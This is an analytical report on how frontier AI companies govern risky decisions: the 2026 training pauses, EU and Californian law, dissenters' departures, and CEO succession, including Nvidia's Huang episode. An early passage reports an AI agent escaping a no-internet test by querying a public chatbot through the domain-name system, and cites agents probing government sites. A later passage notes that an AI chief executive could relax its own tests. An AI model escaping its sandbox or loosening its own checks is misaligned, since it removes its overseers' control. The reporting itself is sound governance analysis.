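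Amodei also described limits on what a slowdown could achieve. He wrote that democracies feel they have to keep their lead over China, and that the stronger forms of global agreement were unlikely. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown later that month, saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

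On 20 September, an AI agent in a test that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI disclosed the escape on 25 September and said it was again pausing the training of its most advanced models. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026), this was the first such escape the company had reported since improving its security in August.

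OpenAI set two conditions for resuming training. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and then attack its own system in further tests. Condon quotes a less specific statement that training would resume "only when we are confident" of additional safeguards. The statement does not identify who has to be confident. This matters because resuming carries the same kind of risk as starting, while a mistaken pause mostly wastes time and money.

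*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic had also temporarily stopped some advanced training. On 30 November, Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, so this looks more like a choice by its leaders than the automatic result of a rule.

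| Decision in 2026 | Who announced it | Decision-maker named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, July to August | OpenAI, in a post under the company's name | No |
| OpenAI's partial pause of work on Astra, 7 August | OpenAI, in a post under the company's name | No |
| Anthropic's pause of some training, reported 2 September | Anthropic | No |
| OpenAI's second training pause, 25 September | OpenAI, with comments from Micah Carroll, who leads its preparations for self-improving AI | No |
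| Anthropic's pause of general releases, 30 November | Amodei, in an essay | Only Amodei, as the person who announced it |

As far as is publicly known, no board made or approved any of these decisions. Directors may have discussed them privately, and OpenAI's committee has the right to request information about such matters. Chief executives normally make urgent operational decisions, and a board would have little reason to object to a short pause after a security failure. But because no one is named, it is impossible to tell whether Altman, a research manager or a group of executives stopped OpenAI's training, or which of them could have refused.

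These pauses are also evidence that concentrated authority can produce restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up time in a competitive market without waiting for a law to require it. They could presumably end the pauses just as freely. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and the 2026 pauses were mostly voluntary.

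The frameworks were designed to judge individual models, so they give little guidance on how fast a company should develop them. A company could approve each model correctly and still develop new ones faster than its researchers could understand the results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on a policy about the pace of development, separate from its safeguards for particular models.

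### What European and Californian law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest in telling companies how to divide responsibility for risk. Signing it helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but they must then give regulators a safety framework that meets the code's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance with the Act by other means.

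The code separates four jobs. A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages its most serious risks. Executives are responsible for managing particular risks. Another executive supports and monitors this work, and must not run the research or product development that creates the risk. Internal auditors or outside assessors check whether the system works. Companies also have to provide enough staff and money and encourage a healthy attitude to risk, which METR (2025) included among the headings of a sample framework for the code.

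These rules could weaken a dominant leader's control over information, since the person who monitors risk does not also have to deliver the product. But the code does not require this person or the board to approve each release, so a chief executive can still make the final decision and comply with the code.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the companies and does not require a board committee or an executive in charge of risk. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how their internal governance ensures that they follow the framework. The law also requires a channel for employees to report dangers anonymously, with regular reports to the company's officers and directors. A warning could then reach them without a manager softening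 it first.

California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. That is a tiny sum for a frontier AI company. The rule may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because a company that names the people who must approve a release could be fined for releasing a model without their approval. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

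OpenAI and Anthropic keep their legal obligations separate from their main safety rules. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and covers laws such as SB 53 in other documents. OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate governance framework for California and the EU in May, but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold for serious harm than the Preparedness Framework, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. For EU purposes, the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees risk. This gives regulators a board to deal with, but a parent company can normally replace the directors of a subsidiary it owns, so these directors are poorly placed to resist OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI's legal department manages changes to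 the Frontier Governance Framework, and the Safety and Security Committee sees the important ones "for oversight", which is not a right to approve them.

The rule that the chief executive makes the final decision is still in an appendix to the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's legal framework refers readers there for more detail. It is unclear whether that reference is enough for California to fine the company if it ignores its own approval process.

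## What happens when senior figures disagree and leave

OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave together. People who disagree with a leader more often leave one at a time, without forcing the leader out.

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two options for people who think their organisation is going wrong. They can leave, which the economist called exit, or stay and argue, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them argue for longer before they leave. A believable threat to leave can make a complaint more effective, but people have less reason to complain when leaving is easier. One of Hirschman's examples was Nigeria's state railway, which stayed bad even though its customers could send goods by lorry. The customers who cared most about good service switched first, so the railway lost its most demanding critics, and the government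 covered its financial losses. AI researchers with offers from several companies are in a similar position to those customers.

In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that departures help determine what kind of people an organisation has. In his account, people apply to organisations that seem to suit them (attraction), organisations hire applicants who seem to fit (selection), and people who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). He traced the pattern to the founder, whose goals shape the first round of hiring. Schneider and colleagues later examined about 13,000 managers in 142 organisations and found that managers in the same organisation tended to have similar personalities. This finding does not show whether hiring or departures made them similar, or whether they also agreed about risk.

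Attrition can greatly reduce the share of dissenters in a company even if hiring is neutral. Suppose 40% of a company's recruits disagree with its leader about safety. If a quarter of the dissenters leave each year but only a tenth of everyone else, and the company replaces everyone who leaves, dissenters will eventually make up about 21% of the staff. If the company also favours applicants who agree with the leader, so that only 20% of recruits are dissenters, their share falls to about 9%. People who think like the leader tend to make the same mistakes, so a company can lose its independent judgment this way even if nobody is afraid to speak.

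### Musk's bid for control of OpenAI

By 2017, OpenAI's founders had decided they needed a for-profit business to raise enough money. Musk had donated $38 million and wanted to control the new business, but the others refused, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Altman testified that they thought no single person should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

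At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer said that Musk had wanted to own more than half of the business and to merge OpenAI with his car company, Tesla. The lawyer also claimed that Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million partway through the discussions (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk answered that initial control made sense for someone providing almost all the money, and that he would have lost it as other investors joined (Bloomberg Tax, *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*).

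The founders were also arguing about money. Brockman testified that Musk would accept a for-profit company only if Musk had complete control and a far larger share than anyone else. According to Piedmont Exedra, Brockman also said Musk objected that Brockman, Altman and Sutskever were asking for too much equity. So the three founders who opposed one-man control on principle also had a financial interest in opposing it.

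Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, and there are at least three explanations for why. OpenAI said at the time that his departure would prevent a conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work. Musk told the jury that he had fallen out with the other founders in 2017. Altman said that Musk had lost confidence in OpenAI's prospects, and pointed to an email in which Musk gave it no chance of mattering against Google's DeepMind without a complete overhaul (Quartz (2026)). But Musk sent that email in December 2018, ten months after he left, so it is weak evidence of his reasons for leaving. The verdict did not settle the question, and Musk said he would appeal.

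Internal dissent worked at OpenAI when three founders together stopped a fourth, Musk, from taking control. Altman testified that Musk's departure improved morale among employees who disliked his "hardcore" approach. But in 2023 Musk founded xAI, where he has the control his OpenAI co-founders refused him.

### The companies that dissenters founded

Seven former leaders of OpenAI founded Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Dario Amodei, one of the founders, had lost trust in OpenAI's leadership. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that arguing with someone else's vision is very unproductive, and that people should instead leave with colleagues they trust and pursue their own.

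Anthropic's founders may have influenced OpenAI more by competing with it than they could have by remaining employees. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. The order suggests that Anthropic influenced the others, but the British government was also pressing companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023.

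Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. Jan Leike, who had led safety research with him, resigned the same week and joined Anthropic. Murati left that September and later founded Thinking Machines Lab. After her departure, none of the executives associated with Altman's dismissal remained in OpenAI's leadership (Fortune, 2024).

Senior people soon left these new companies too. Daniel Gross, the co-founder and chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, left in June 2025 after Meta tried to buy the company. Sutskever then became chief executive, which gave him formal authority in addition to his scientific reputation. At Thinking Machines, co-founder Andrew Tulloch moved to Meta in late 2025. In January 2026, Murati announced that the company had parted ways with another co-founder, chief technology officer Barret Zoph, who returned to OpenAI with two colleagues.

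Most people who left OpenAI's safety teams did not start a new organization. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 employees working on AGI safety, only about 16 remained by that August. He did not think they had coordinated and described them as "sort of individually giving up". Researchers who leave separately over several months have none of the bargaining power that OpenAI's staff had in 2023, even if as many eventually leave.

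Under OpenAI's exit agreements, former employees could also lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox reported them in May 2024. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares.

OpenAI employees were still publicly calling for a coordinated slowdown in 2026, although Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) had suggested that the departures that month might be "the last gasp of dissent" over the company's strategy. New people can become dissenters or arrive as dissenters, which Schneider's model allows for but does not emphasise.

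### The departures from xAI

Musk founded xAI with 11 other people, and all of them have reportedly left. Kyle Kosic went to OpenAI in mid-2024, and Christian Szegedy left in February 2025. Igor Babuschkin left that August to start an investment firm, and Greg Yang left in January 2026 for health reasons. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba resigned within a day of each other in February 2026, by which point six of the 11 had left (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reports that the last two, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, had left by 28 March.

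Accounts of why people left xAI conflict. Musk said that some departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution" that required parting with people. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* described a different account from two former employees who spoke anonymously to The Verge. One said that many colleagues were disillusioned with the sexual content that xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced and with its lack of safety standards. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Frustration that Grok had not caught up with its competitors was another reported cause.

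Neither anonymous source claimed to speak for the co-founders, who had several possible reasons to leave. Ba reportedly resigned amid tension over demands to improve the models' performance, a dispute about product or management. SpaceX had bought xAI a week earlier at a valuation of $250 billion, so founders who owned shares may also have felt rich enough to leave. Musk later said that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it (Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026)). That could mean he had lost confidence in the founders, they had lost confidence in him, or both.

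Musk had the final say both before and after the departures, but they removed the people whose reputations and long involvement made them best placed to tell him he was wrong. After Wu and Ba left, he told the remaining staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart*, 2026). That would have discouraged an employee who thought a release needed more time.

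### OpenAI's executive departures in 2026

At least 11 senior figures left OpenAI between April and mid-July 2026, according to 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026). More left in August.

| Month of departure | Person and job | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| April | Bill Peebles, head of the video generator Sora; Kevin Weil, head of science | OpenAI was cutting back projects outside its main business |
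| July | Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy | Health; she remained an adviser |
| July | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | A reorganisation |
| July | Joshua Achiam, chief futurist | No clear public reason |
| August | Brad Lightcap, former chief operating officer | To "start something new" |
| August | Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer | A change in sales strategy |
| August | Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics | No clear public reason |
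| August | Chris Malone, head of data centres | OpenAI had divided his job among three executives |

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributed the executive changes mainly to strategy before OpenAI's expected stock market listing, and one of its sources called them a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. In The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*, Hayden Field suggested that some executives might be cashing in their shares and that the company would save on salaries. Field's sources thought executive changes were normal before a listing, but not so many in such a short time.

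Many of the departing executives' responsibilities went to Brockman. He had given up most of his management duties when Altman became chief executive in 2019 (Сизов, *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії*, 2026). In July 2026 he took over the ChatGPT business from Simo (PYMNTS, *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure*, 2026). By late August he was running consumer and business products, the coding tool Codex and the computing infrastructure, and Thibault Sottiaux, who heads product, joked that in the end everyone reports to Greg.

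Brockman still reports to Altman, who has been concentrating on the listing and the company's long-term direction. Field thinks Altman trusts Brockman with so much partly because Brockman resigned in protest within hours of Altman's dismissal in 2023. She doubts that Brockman planned to accumulate power and thinks he mostly filled gaps as they appeared.

Brockman told CNBC in August that OpenAI's departures were not unusual and that departures from other organisations got less attention. He said that he and Altman provided continuity: "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant." The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* described the two as taking on the responsibilities everyone else had given up. Brockman is right that OpenAI gets unusual attention, and a dozen people are a tiny fraction of its roughly 4,500 employees. However, the departures were mostly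 of people who ran whole parts of the company, and low overall turnover would not make up for losing them.

### What the stated reasons reveal

Heidecke, Achiam and Bakalar all worked on safety or ethics, but this does not show that they left over a dispute about either. About two months before he left, Achiam testified that Altman had always been honest with him. Malone's departure looks more like a response to losing status, since he had reported directly to Brockman and then ended up lower in the hierarchy.

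Leike's departure in 2024 is much better evidence of a dispute over safety. He said publicly that safety had taken second place to products, that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He then did similar work for a competitor. Even this dispute was partly about resources, because a safety team that cannot get enough computing power is losing it to other teams.

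People who leave quietly may still have disagreed. An executive who owns shares in a company about to list has a financial reason not to criticise it, and most people want a good reference. Companies have reasons to describe an awkward departure as planned, and a dismissed executive may prefer to describe the dismissal as a matter of principle. Emails or memos written before anyone decided to leave would be better evidence than either side's public statements, but outsiders usually see them only when someone sues.

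### How many people can still contest a decision at OpenAI

No public record shows how many people at OpenAI can effectively challenge a release. Palazzolo's organisation chart, *OpenAI*, last updated on 16 July, listed more than 30 people with power at the company, but having power over a department is different from being able to stop a model's release. The departures did not change the formal rules on who approves a release, and the board's safety committee gained an experienced critic when Christiano joined in September.

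However, there are probably fewer independent opinions among the executives. If three executives each have an independent 30% chance of objecting to a dangerous release, the chance that at least one objects is 66%. If one person takes over all three jobs, it falls to 30%. That person's objection might carry more weight than one from any of the three, and Brockman, as a co-founder, is harder to ignore than a recent recruit. But he is also responsible for the products that a delay would hurt, and he has been Altman's closest ally at the company since 2023. Altman once promised to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both thought it necessary, but that promise stopped being much of a check once Sutskever had left.

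OpenAI also combined jobs on the safety side. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace Heidecke. Such an executive can order researchers to fix a problem without negotiating with another department, but has to weigh the resulting delay against their own research goals. To follow the European code of practice, OpenAI would need someone other than this executive to monitor risk.

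At the end of July, OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team, which had assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other teams. The Next Web noted that the company had not said who now approves those assessments. But about a week after disbanding the team, OpenAI restricted its work on Astra, so someone could still deliver very unwelcome news, at least soon after a serious security failure.

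### When leaving helps and when it adds to the danger

A dissenter who founds a company can act on a different judgment rather than only recommend it. Amodei could only advise against a release at OpenAI, but as Anthropic's chief executive he withheld Mythos. When he called for a slowdown, the heads of three competitors responded within days. A new company also gives unhappy researchers another place to work, which can strengthen their position with their current employer.

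The danger is that the new company can also release a dangerous model. Suppose one of the two judges in the earlier example, who together let through 4% of dangerous releases, leaves and founds a company that also lets through only 4%. The old company, with one judge left, then lets through 20%, and the chance that at least one of the two companies releases a given kind of dangerous model rises from 4% to 23%.

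But if the leader had always ignored the second judge, the old company's rate was already 20%, so the departure adds only three percentage points. The new company would cancel out that increase if its example or criticism led the old one to cut its rate from 20% to about 17%. A departure therefore does the most harm when the person leaving still had real influence, and may do some good when they had none. Amodei's account of how OpenAI made decisions suggests that he had less influence than his senior position implied, though OpenAI's leaders might remember it differently.

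Each new company, even one whose founders wanted to be careful, also gives the researchers who stay behind more reason to carry on, because they fear that a competitor will move faster, as Coxon described.

Departures also spread judgment less widely than the number of new companies suggests, because many of the people who leave go to work for another of the same few chief executives. Kosic moved from xAI to OpenAI, Zoph returned to OpenAI, and three people who had run Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, joined Meta. If the most worried researchers collect at Anthropic, it may become more cautious while the companies they left become less so. The higher share of Anthropic's staff who signed the July letter fits this pattern but could have other explanations.

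## What happens when a founder or chief executive departs

The leader still makes the company's decisions after a dissenter leaves, but when the leader leaves, someone else has to make them, and the company may discover that some of its policies were only the former leader's preferences. A leader will probably leave a frontier AI company before long. If each of the five leaders independently had a 5% chance of leaving in any year, for any reason, the chance that at least one would leave within three years would be 54%.

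### Weber's routes to a successor

Weber thought succession was difficult for a charismatic group because the group had to pass on something that followers believed belonged to one person. He described six ways of doing this, and most have counterparts in business.

| Route | Example outside business | Corporate counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Search for someone with the right qualities | The search for a child who shows the signs of being the next Dalai Lama | A board's search for a chief executive |
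| Oracle or lot | Ancient peoples' use of oracles to choose leaders | None |
| Naming by the leader | Stalin's claim that Lenin had chosen him | A departing chief executive recommends a deputy |
| Naming by the leader's staff | Cardinals' choice of a pope | Senior partners elect the head of a consulting firm |
| Heredity | Kim Jong Il's succession to his father in North Korea | Lachlan Murdoch's succession to his father as chairman of News Corp |
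| Transfer of the charisma to an office | The ordination of priests | Powers that belong to whoever is chief executive |

Weber explained that people accept a leader chosen by lot or oracle because they trust the method, whatever they think of the person chosen. A board that hires a well-known recruitment firm gets some of the same benefit. The search may still favour charisma over suitability, as Khurana found when he studied how companies choose chief executives.

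When Steve Jobs resigned as Apple's chief executive in 2011, his resignation letter recommended Tim Cook as his successor, and the board, which had the legal power to choose, appointed Cook the same day. Cook had already run the company during Jobs's medical leaves, so employees and investors did not have to rely on Jobs's opinion of him.

In Weber's account, the staff closest to the old leader name a successor by recognising the right person, often unanimously, rather than by holding an ordinary election. OpenAI's staff came close to this in 2023, except that they chose the leader the board had just dismissed.

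The transfer of charisma to an office is the most relevant route for safety. In Catholic teaching, a sacrament is valid whatever the priest's character, because his power comes from his ordination. If a company had fully made this change, its employees would follow the safety decisions of a chief executive nobody admired and would not take orders from an admired founder who no longer held the job.

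### What illness and sudden death reveal

Ordinary departures are poor evidence of how much a leader mattered, because a company's results often influence who leaves and when. Departures caused by illness or sudden death mostly avoid this problem.

*Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), by Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon, uses hospital records and the accounts of nearly 13,000 Danish companies, most of them small or medium-sized, to examine how a company's results change when its chief executive is in hospital. A company usually keeps the same chief executive after a temporary absence, so the effect of the absence is not mixed with the effect of a successor.

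Profitability and investment fell while chief executives were in hospital. The effect was larger for younger chief executives, for growing or family-controlled companies, and in industries that depend on skilled people. The illnesses of other senior executives had no similar effect. Companies may be better at covering for a sick finance chief than for a sick chief executive, or the other executives may matter less to results.

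Like the companies that suffered most, frontier AI companies are growing quickly and depend on skilled people. But they have thousands of employees and several layers of management, whereas a small Danish company may have nobody else who can sign a contract. The study also measured the effect of a leader's temporary absence, not the effect of replacing one.

Young companies tend to do worse after their founder dies. The economists Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide compared several hundred young Norwegian companies whose founders had died with similar companies whose founders were still alive. The companies that had lost their founders had a survival rate about 20% lower two years after the death, and about 60% lower sales and 17% fewer employees after four years.

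These effects are very large, but losing the founder's judgment is only one possible cause. A founder's death can also pass the shares to heirs who disagree, make banks nervous and distress a small staff. The companies were also at an age when founders often know their customers personally.

Large public companies have too few sudden deaths for the same kind of study, so researchers look at share prices instead. Timothy Quigley, Craig Crossland and Robert Campbell (2017) examined 240 sudden deaths of American chief executives between 1950 and 2009. They measured how far each company's shares moved in either direction, because a 5% rise at one company and a 5% fall at another would average to zero even though investors thought both people mattered.

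One study found that share price reactions to the deaths of chief executives grew much larger over six decades. This is good evidence that investors increasingly believe chief executives matter, but not that investors are right. The reaction to a founder's death can also be positive. In a much smaller 1985 study of 53 sudden deaths of senior executives, Bruce Johnson and colleagues found that share prices tended to rise when the executive had founded the company. Some investors may have thought that the founder had stayed too long and could not be removed.

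### Former chief executives who stay on the board

A leader can also give up the job but keep some of the influence. Quigley and Hambrick (2012) studied 181 successions at high-technology companies. When the former chief executive stayed on as board chair, the new one made fewer strategic changes, and performance stayed closer to what it had been before. Boards that want little change may be more likely to keep a predecessor, but the researchers tried to account for this and still found the effect.

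A new chief executive may hesitate to close a project or reverse a policy if the person who started it now chairs the board. That hesitation could help preserve a founder's safety policy, whether the founder was careful or careless.

The effect could be stronger at companies where founders control the votes. If Mark Zuckerberg gave up running Meta but kept his shares, his successor would answer to directors whom Zuckerberg could replace. Most of the former chief executives in the study presumably lacked that power and could only argue with a successor or persuade the other directors.

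### Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia

The AI industry's most prominent recent test of succession was at Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips used to train advanced models. Its co-founder, Jensen Huang, had led it for 33 years and had become one of the best-known people in AI. The comparison is only indirect, because Nvidia does not decide whether OpenAI or Anthropic releases a model.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive, then replaced her with Emmett Shear within days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Within five days of his removal, OpenAI announced an agreement for him to return under a new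 initial board chaired by Bret Taylor.

Nvidia's shares fell when trading opened, by 14% according to the Associated Press or 12% according to NBC News, both cited in Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). The shares recovered much of the loss and closed about 4% down. APA's *Nvidia-Aktie fällt um 4 % nach Rücktritt von Huang* (2026) reported that investors were moving money into other large chip companies, so they seemed more worried about Nvidia than about demand for chips.

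Huang had no obvious successor at Nvidia. *Who could replace Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO?* (Cameron, 2026) quotes John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, as saying that Huang had "seemingly deliberately refused to create any number two". An analyst at the research firm Bernstein, which had halved its price target for the shares, said, "Jensen is Nvidia." The company disagreed that it depended so much on one man. Jones described the remaining leaders as experienced and expected operations, customer commitments and product plans to continue "without interruption".

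Five days later, Kress presented Nvidia's quarterly results. *Nvidia's earnings boom meets a governance test* (Estrada, 2026) reported that revenue had risen 103% in a year to $115.8 billion and that the company had raised its growth forecast. These figures could not show how Nvidia would do without Huang, because he was still in charge when the quarter ended on 25 October. Jones said on the earnings call that the board did not intend to reinstate him and had hired the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles to find his replacement.

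Kress's position was harder than that of someone who takes over after a death, because Huang was available and wanted to come back. Hours before the earnings call, he had said he would be "honored" to return (Hinchliffe, 2026, *Colette Kress on first Nvidia earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Nvidia employees, investors and Elon Musk signed a petition, "Stand with Jensen," that began the day after he resigned and asked the board to bring him back while an independent investigation continued.

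Huang could not vote himself back in, since he owned only about 3.6% of the company. He might have been able to nominate directors, because Nvidia lets some shareholders who have held at least 3% for three years do so (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Proxy Rules Set Conditions for Any Jensen Huang Board Nomination* (2026)). But any nominees would have needed other shareholders' votes.

### The board's reversal

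On 23 November, 11 days after the resignation and six days after Jones had ruled out Huang's return, Nvidia announced that the board had voted unanimously to reinstate him. The directors said their discussions with Huang had satisfied them that he was candid and able to lead. They also said information from senior US officials had made them confident that he posed no risk to national security.

The directors did not wait for their own investigation to finish, but they said it would continue, and Huang promised to cooperate. They kept some of the changes they had made in his absence. Jones remained chair, and a new committee of independent directors would still oversee national security risks and compliance with US limits on chip exports. Nvidia also began looking for its first chief compliance officer.

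President Trump said he had persuaded the board, telling CNBC that it "decided to do what we wanted them to do". The directors' statement credited the government only with input on national security. Investors and technology executives had also pressed for Huang's return, and the petition had more than 180,000 signatures by the end, according to Xinhua's *Huang's Nvidia return lifts markets, raises governance concerns* (2026). Steve Sosnick, a strategist at Interactive Brokers, told Xinhua that the episode suggested Huang was "too big to be fired", but that nobody could determine how much influence the government had compared with shareholders.

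Several governance experts thought the board had failed. In the Associated Press article *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026), Peter Cohan of Babson College said Huang had now seen he could do anything he wanted. Nada Kakabadse of Henley Business School blamed an American culture of "leader heroes", in which people believe only founders can guide their companies through difficult times.

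Huang's supporters thought the board had been wrong to let him go. Paul Graham, who founded the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote that he had never seen the technology world more unanimous about anything. The analyst Dan Ives said that the board knew it had no choice (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Days earlier, after the results, Ives had written approvingly that the board had drawn a line on Huang's return, so professional opinion about how much a company needs its founder can change quickly.

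Altman's brief removal from OpenAI had already shown that a board can have the right to choose a leader but be unable to make its choice last. Huang's return shows that this can also happen at a profitable public company with ordinary shares, and without employees threatening to resign en masse.

### What the share price measured

Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% on the day Huang returned, their largest one-day gain since 2003. *Nvidia stock surges 31% as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* (Hilotin, 2026) put the increase in the company's value at nearly $1 trillion. A share price reacts only to news that investors did not already expect, which may explain why the shares lost only 4% on the day he resigned.

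Suppose a company is worth 100 with its founder and 70 without. If investors already think there is an 80% chance that the founder will leave, the company trades at 76 (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 70). When the founder resigns, the price falls only 8%, to 70. If investors later see a 10% chance that the founder will return, the company trades at 73, and a return raises the price by 37%, to 100. The founder adds 30 to the company's value in both cases, but the return moves the price more because investors expected it less.

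Something like this probably happened at Nvidia. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company lost about $600 billion in value between the start of the board's investigation and the resignation. It lost more in the following week. When Huang came back, Nvidia's value rose 31.5%, or nearly $1 trillion, which implies that it was worth a little over $3 trillion just before his return, compared with about $4 trillion on the day he left. However, other AI companies' shares also fell that week, so Huang's absence may not explain the whole decline.

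The 31.5% is also a poor estimate of how well Huang manages Nvidia. On the same day, investors learned that the dispute over Nvidia's leadership had ended and that the president strongly supported Huang, which could matter because the company's sales to China depend on government permission. Some investors had worried that Nvidia would cut its investments in other AI companies without him. The research on charisma and investors suggests that investors may also have overestimated him.

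### What frontier AI companies have disclosed about succession

Nvidia had no publicly known succession plan when Huang resigned, as AFP's *Who could replace Huang as Nvidia CEO?* (2026) noted. None of the five frontier AI companies appears to have publicly named a successor to its leader either, and their disclosures about succession mostly concern who would hold the votes.

| Company | What is public | Who would choose the next leader |
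|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman's hope of handing over to an AI model | OpenAI Group's board |
| Anthropic | The founders' special share lasts while at least three founders remain | The board, most of which the trust can choose |
| Google DeepMind | No named successor | Alphabet's management |
| Meta | Zuckerberg's shares would pass to whomever he has chosen | The board, which whoever controls his votes can replace |
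| xAI | Only Class B shareholders can remove Musk from SpaceX | SpaceX's board, most of which Class B holders elect |

Boards have reasons not to name a successor. The successor may leave if the wait is too long, executives who were passed over may join a competitor, and staff may start taking their problems to the successor while the chief executive is still in charge. A company could avoid these problems by naming only the person who would take over in an emergency, or by publishing the procedure without any names. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have guidelines on succession, including in an emergency. Nasdaq, where Nvidia, Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic are listed, has no equivalent rule.

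Altman has said the most about his own replacement. In a *Forbes* interview in February 2026, he said he ultimately wanted to hand leadership of OpenAI to an AI model. He reasoned that if the company's goal is to build AI that can run companies, OpenAI should be willing to go first. "I would never stand in the way of that," he said (quoted in Agarwal, 2026, *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*).

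This statement concerns the distant or not-so-distant future and does not settle who would run OpenAI if Altman fell ill tomorrow. Brockman is the most likely successor because he has taken over so many of the company's operations, but those responsibilities do not entitle him to the job. The directors would have to choose, as they would if Altman ever wanted to appoint an AI model to succeed him.

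An AI chief executive would also cause a problem under OpenAI's existing rules, because the Preparedness Framework gives the chief executive the final decision on releasing models and changing the framework itself. Unless the board stepped in, a model in that job could approve the release of its own successor or relax the tests it had to pass. In Weber's terms, Altman proposed a successor chosen for its qualities and named by the leader, but he did not address the harder question of which powers should go with the office.

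### Keeping the business running and keeping safety commitments

An orderly succession usually means that salaries are paid, customers get their products and investors stay calm. A company can do all this while its safety commitments weaken. The new chief executive might shorten testing, interpret a vague threshold more leniently or end a pause that only their predecessor had wanted. None of these changes would interrupt operations, and some would increase revenue.

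The absence and death studies could not detect changes of this kind, because they measured only business results and share prices. Share prices could even rise because a company had become less careful, since investors who think a pause is costing money may welcome a successor who ends it.

Nvidia's case has the same gap. The share price reflected how investors felt about Huang's return, but not whether the company was complying better with chip export limits. To judge compliance, it would be more useful to know what the new committee examined, which sales it questioned and whether Huang accepted its decisions. During his absence, the compliance teams reported directly to the committee and to Kress. That change will have outlasted the circumstances that produced it if the teams still report directly to the directors now that he is back.

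Some safety rules at a frontier AI company would still apply under a new leader. Amodei's successor at Anthropic would still need to decide with the Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could still halt a release that Altman's successor had approved. Requiring a second approval would limit the damage if the new leader were less careful than the old one. Suppose the old chief executive would wrongly approve 10% of dangerous releases and the new one 30%. If the chief executive decides alone, the share of dangerous releases approved rises by 20 percentage points. If an independent colleague who wrongly approves 20% must also agree, the share rises by four points, from 2% to 6%.

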